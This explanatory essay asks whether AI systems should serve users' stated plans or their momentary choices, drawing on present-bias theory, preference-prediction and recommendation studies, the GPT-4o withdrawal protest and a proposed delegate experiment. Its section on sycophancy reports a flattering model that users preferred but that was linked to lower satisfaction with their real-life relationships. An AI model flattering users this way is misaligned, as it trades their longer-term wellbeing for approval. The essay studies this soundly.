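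The model predicted participants' choices correctly 74% of the time when it had their past choices and 71% when it had their instructions, compared with 65% when it knew nothing about them. Two past choices could be as useful as a full set of instructions if they weren't from the easiest questions. Participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on a participant's choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time.

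Before making the new choices, participants also decided which version should choose for them, and this could affect their pay. Among those for whom one version did better, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most had picked the version they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was mistaken beliefs rather than indifference.

The researchers counted a prediction as right if it matched what the participant later chose on the spot. That standard is sensible for lotteries, where neither option is a temptation, but it would be a poor one for the woman with β = 0.6. A system that had watched her on earlier paydays would correctly predict that she takes the $30, while one that followed her written instruction to make her wait would be marked wrong. *Should I State or Should I Show?* leaves present bias to future research because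 present bias can make a person's true preferences unclear.

When the researchers gave the AI both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the same holds for choices about time, a user who writes "make me save" after a year of spending would get different treatment from the two models, and she might not know it.

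### Flattering, neutral or challenging

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose between styles of advice. The styles came from the same model, a version of GPT-4o, given three sets of instructions. The sycophantic (flattering) version agreed with users and supported their views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

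In one experiment, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three versions, without labels. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

A separate study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three versions or to no AI and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the flattering one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life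 social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, while users of the neutral version rated theirs 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people.

There is only weak evidence that the doer picks the flattering AI and the planner is worse off for it. The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the people who chose the flattering AI were not the ones who used it for three weeks. Those three weeks also did not put people off. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

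Users may not have known that the AI was affecting them, because each person used only one version and had nothing to compare it with. If so, asking users afterwards whether they are happy with an AI will not reveal any harm they cannot trace to it.

### What people would ideally read

Designers of recommendation systems faced this problem before chatbots were common. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read individual news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one recommendation system to predict the first answer and another to predict the second.

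A new group of 6,488 people reacted to 42 posts about articles, and each then received one recommendation, chosen by one of the two systems or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have made different recommendations. The system aimed at ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the one aimed at actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

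| Measure | Aimed at actual preferences | Aimed at ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

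Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. People also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the system aimed at ideal preferences.

A company that counted only clicks would have picked the other system. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge, 2024) describes this weakness more generally. Systems that infer what people want from their clicks, views and purchases also learn people's biases, so organisations need measures of preference that account for those biases.

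Still, Khambatta and colleagues tested only one article, and people rated it minutes after reading it. Their finances couldn't have improved by then, so "better off" was at best a prediction. Participants also didn't pay for the service, and the difference in willingness to use it again was small.

Readers enjoyed the scandal more but rated the finance tips as more worthwhile. In the later results on flattery, users enjoyed the flattering AI more and also rated it as more helpful. Perhaps people find it harder to tell flattery from good advice about their own lives than to tell gossip from financial advice.

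### The protest over GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o from most users' accounts. Willison (2025) noted that users got no transition period. Many protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

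*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% said people relied on it for work or similar tasks. Others objected to losing the choice. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says, "you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

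Complaints on Reddit were also only partly about emotional attachment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined a set of roughly 4,900 posts, 27% of which complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. About three in ten of those complaints involved emotional engagement with the model.

Altman described the problem in terms similar to the planner-doer model. In a statement quoted by Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he worried about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". In a longer extract in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he adds that it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

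It is hard to say whether planners or doers were protesting. A person who misses a warm reply tonight may want an immediate pleasure, but the campaign went on too long to be a passing impulse. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Some users also described lasting benefits. In a popular Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. However, people who write such posts are not typical users, and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts.

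When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, however, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users had been promised access, and they had to select GPT-4o instead of a newer default. Wu also notes that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during an emotional conversation, whichever one the user had picked. The final withdrawal set off a second protest. Fortune (2026) reports that a podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about GPT-4o during recording.

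The protest over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is a poor test of whether people want an AI to protect their plans. OpenAI counted less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, but it introduced the model mainly as a more capable one. Nobody had asked the company in advance to take GPT-4o away. The protest shows that people resent losing an option without warning, but they might feel differently about a limit they had set themselves.

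### Why a survey and a click can disagree

People usually answer surveys when no reward is immediately available, and they answer much as the woman does when both payments are a year away. When they click, the reward is seconds away, as it is for her on payday. Survey answers therefore tend to reflect the planner's preferences, while clicks tend to reflect the doer's.

Suppose she can read about a scandal, which brings 5 units of pleasure immediately, or about pensions, which brings 1 unit immediately and 6 later. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, her preference depends on when someone asks:

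- **A week ahead**, she discounts everything, so the scandal is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the pension article 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.
- **At the click**, the scandal is worth 5 and the pension article 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6.
- **Looking back**, if she gives pleasure and benefit equal weight, the scandal was worth 5 and the pension article 7.

She prefers the scandal article only at the moment she clicks. The same numbers would explain why readers enjoyed one article more but felt better off after reading the other.

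The wording of a question may matter as well as its timing. Khambatta and colleagues asked about actual and ideal preferences in the same session and still got different answers, so wording can elicit the planner's preferences without any delay. The word "ideally" may also prompt people to say what sounds respectable. Someone who thinks people ought to read about pensions may have no plan to do so, and an AI that kept recommending such articles would be following a social norm rather than the user's own plans.

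People can also choose against their stated wishes because they lack information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the dataset in which truthfulness was the most common request. In two, the user had picked the answer with the most factual errors. Those users probably didn't notice the errors, which would explain their choices without a conflict between planner and doer.

Finally, a survey can miss the need for restraint in naive people, who see no reason to ask for a strict delegate and don't want one when they have to choose. Their survey answers and their clicks would then both count against restraint, even if they would have been glad of it a month later.

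### Asking three times

In a fair test, researchers would therefore ask the same people in advance, at the moment of temptation and afterwards, and the answers would have real consequences.

Suppose participants owe an hour of tedious work every Monday for eight weeks, but can put it off until Thursday by doing 64 minutes instead. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimate a β of 0.89 for such work, which means that on Monday, 64 minutes of work on Thursday feel like about 57 minutes of work that day. A typical participant would therefore be expected to plan to work on Monday, but want to postpone when Monday comes.

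A week before the first session, participants make their plans and choose one of two AI delegates to schedule the work. The strict one follows the plan, and the flexible one does whatever the participant asks on the day. The researchers give most participants the delegate they chose but assign the rest a delegate at random. Otherwise only people who wanted the strict delegate would try it, and the researchers could learn little from their opinions about what other people would think of it.

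Each Monday, participants say whether they want to postpone. Those with the strict delegate need a way to overrule it in case they fall ill or have an emergency. The researchers could let some participants overrule it for free and charge others a small fee, to see how much an easy override weakens the strict delegate.

The right to overrule a delegate may also affect who accepts one. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human's in 66% of choices. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations, but the adjustments made the decisions less accurate. A strict delegate that is easy to overrule might likewise attract more users but help each of them less.

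A month after the last session, participants see a record of what their delegate did and choose a delegate again for another eight weeks of real work. This second choice is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because a participant who chooses the strict delegate again has to work under it.

| In advance | On Mondays | Afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses strict | Often wants to postpone | Chooses strict | She wants help keeping to her plans |
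| Chooses strict | Often wants to postpone | Chooses flexible | Her plan overlooked something, or the restraint felt worse than she expected |
| Chooses flexible | Often postpones | Chooses strict | She had not foreseen her own present bias |
| Chooses flexible | Often postpones | Chooses flexible | She does not regard postponing as a mistake |
| Chooses flexible | Rarely postpones | Chooses flexible | She needs no help |

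The second pattern is the most ambiguous, so the researchers should also ask participants why they wanted to postpone. A woman whose child was ill on three Mondays had good reasons that her plan did not allow for. One who just found the work boring may be rejecting the strict delegate because it would not let her postpone, which is why she once wanted it.

Chatbots need a slightly different test, because users may not notice what flattery does to them. Participants could choose each Sunday how critical their AI should be that week, and could switch during any conversation. The researchers would also have each person use every style for a few weeks, in random order, then show them how their sleep, spending or social life had changed under each before asking which they wanted to keep.
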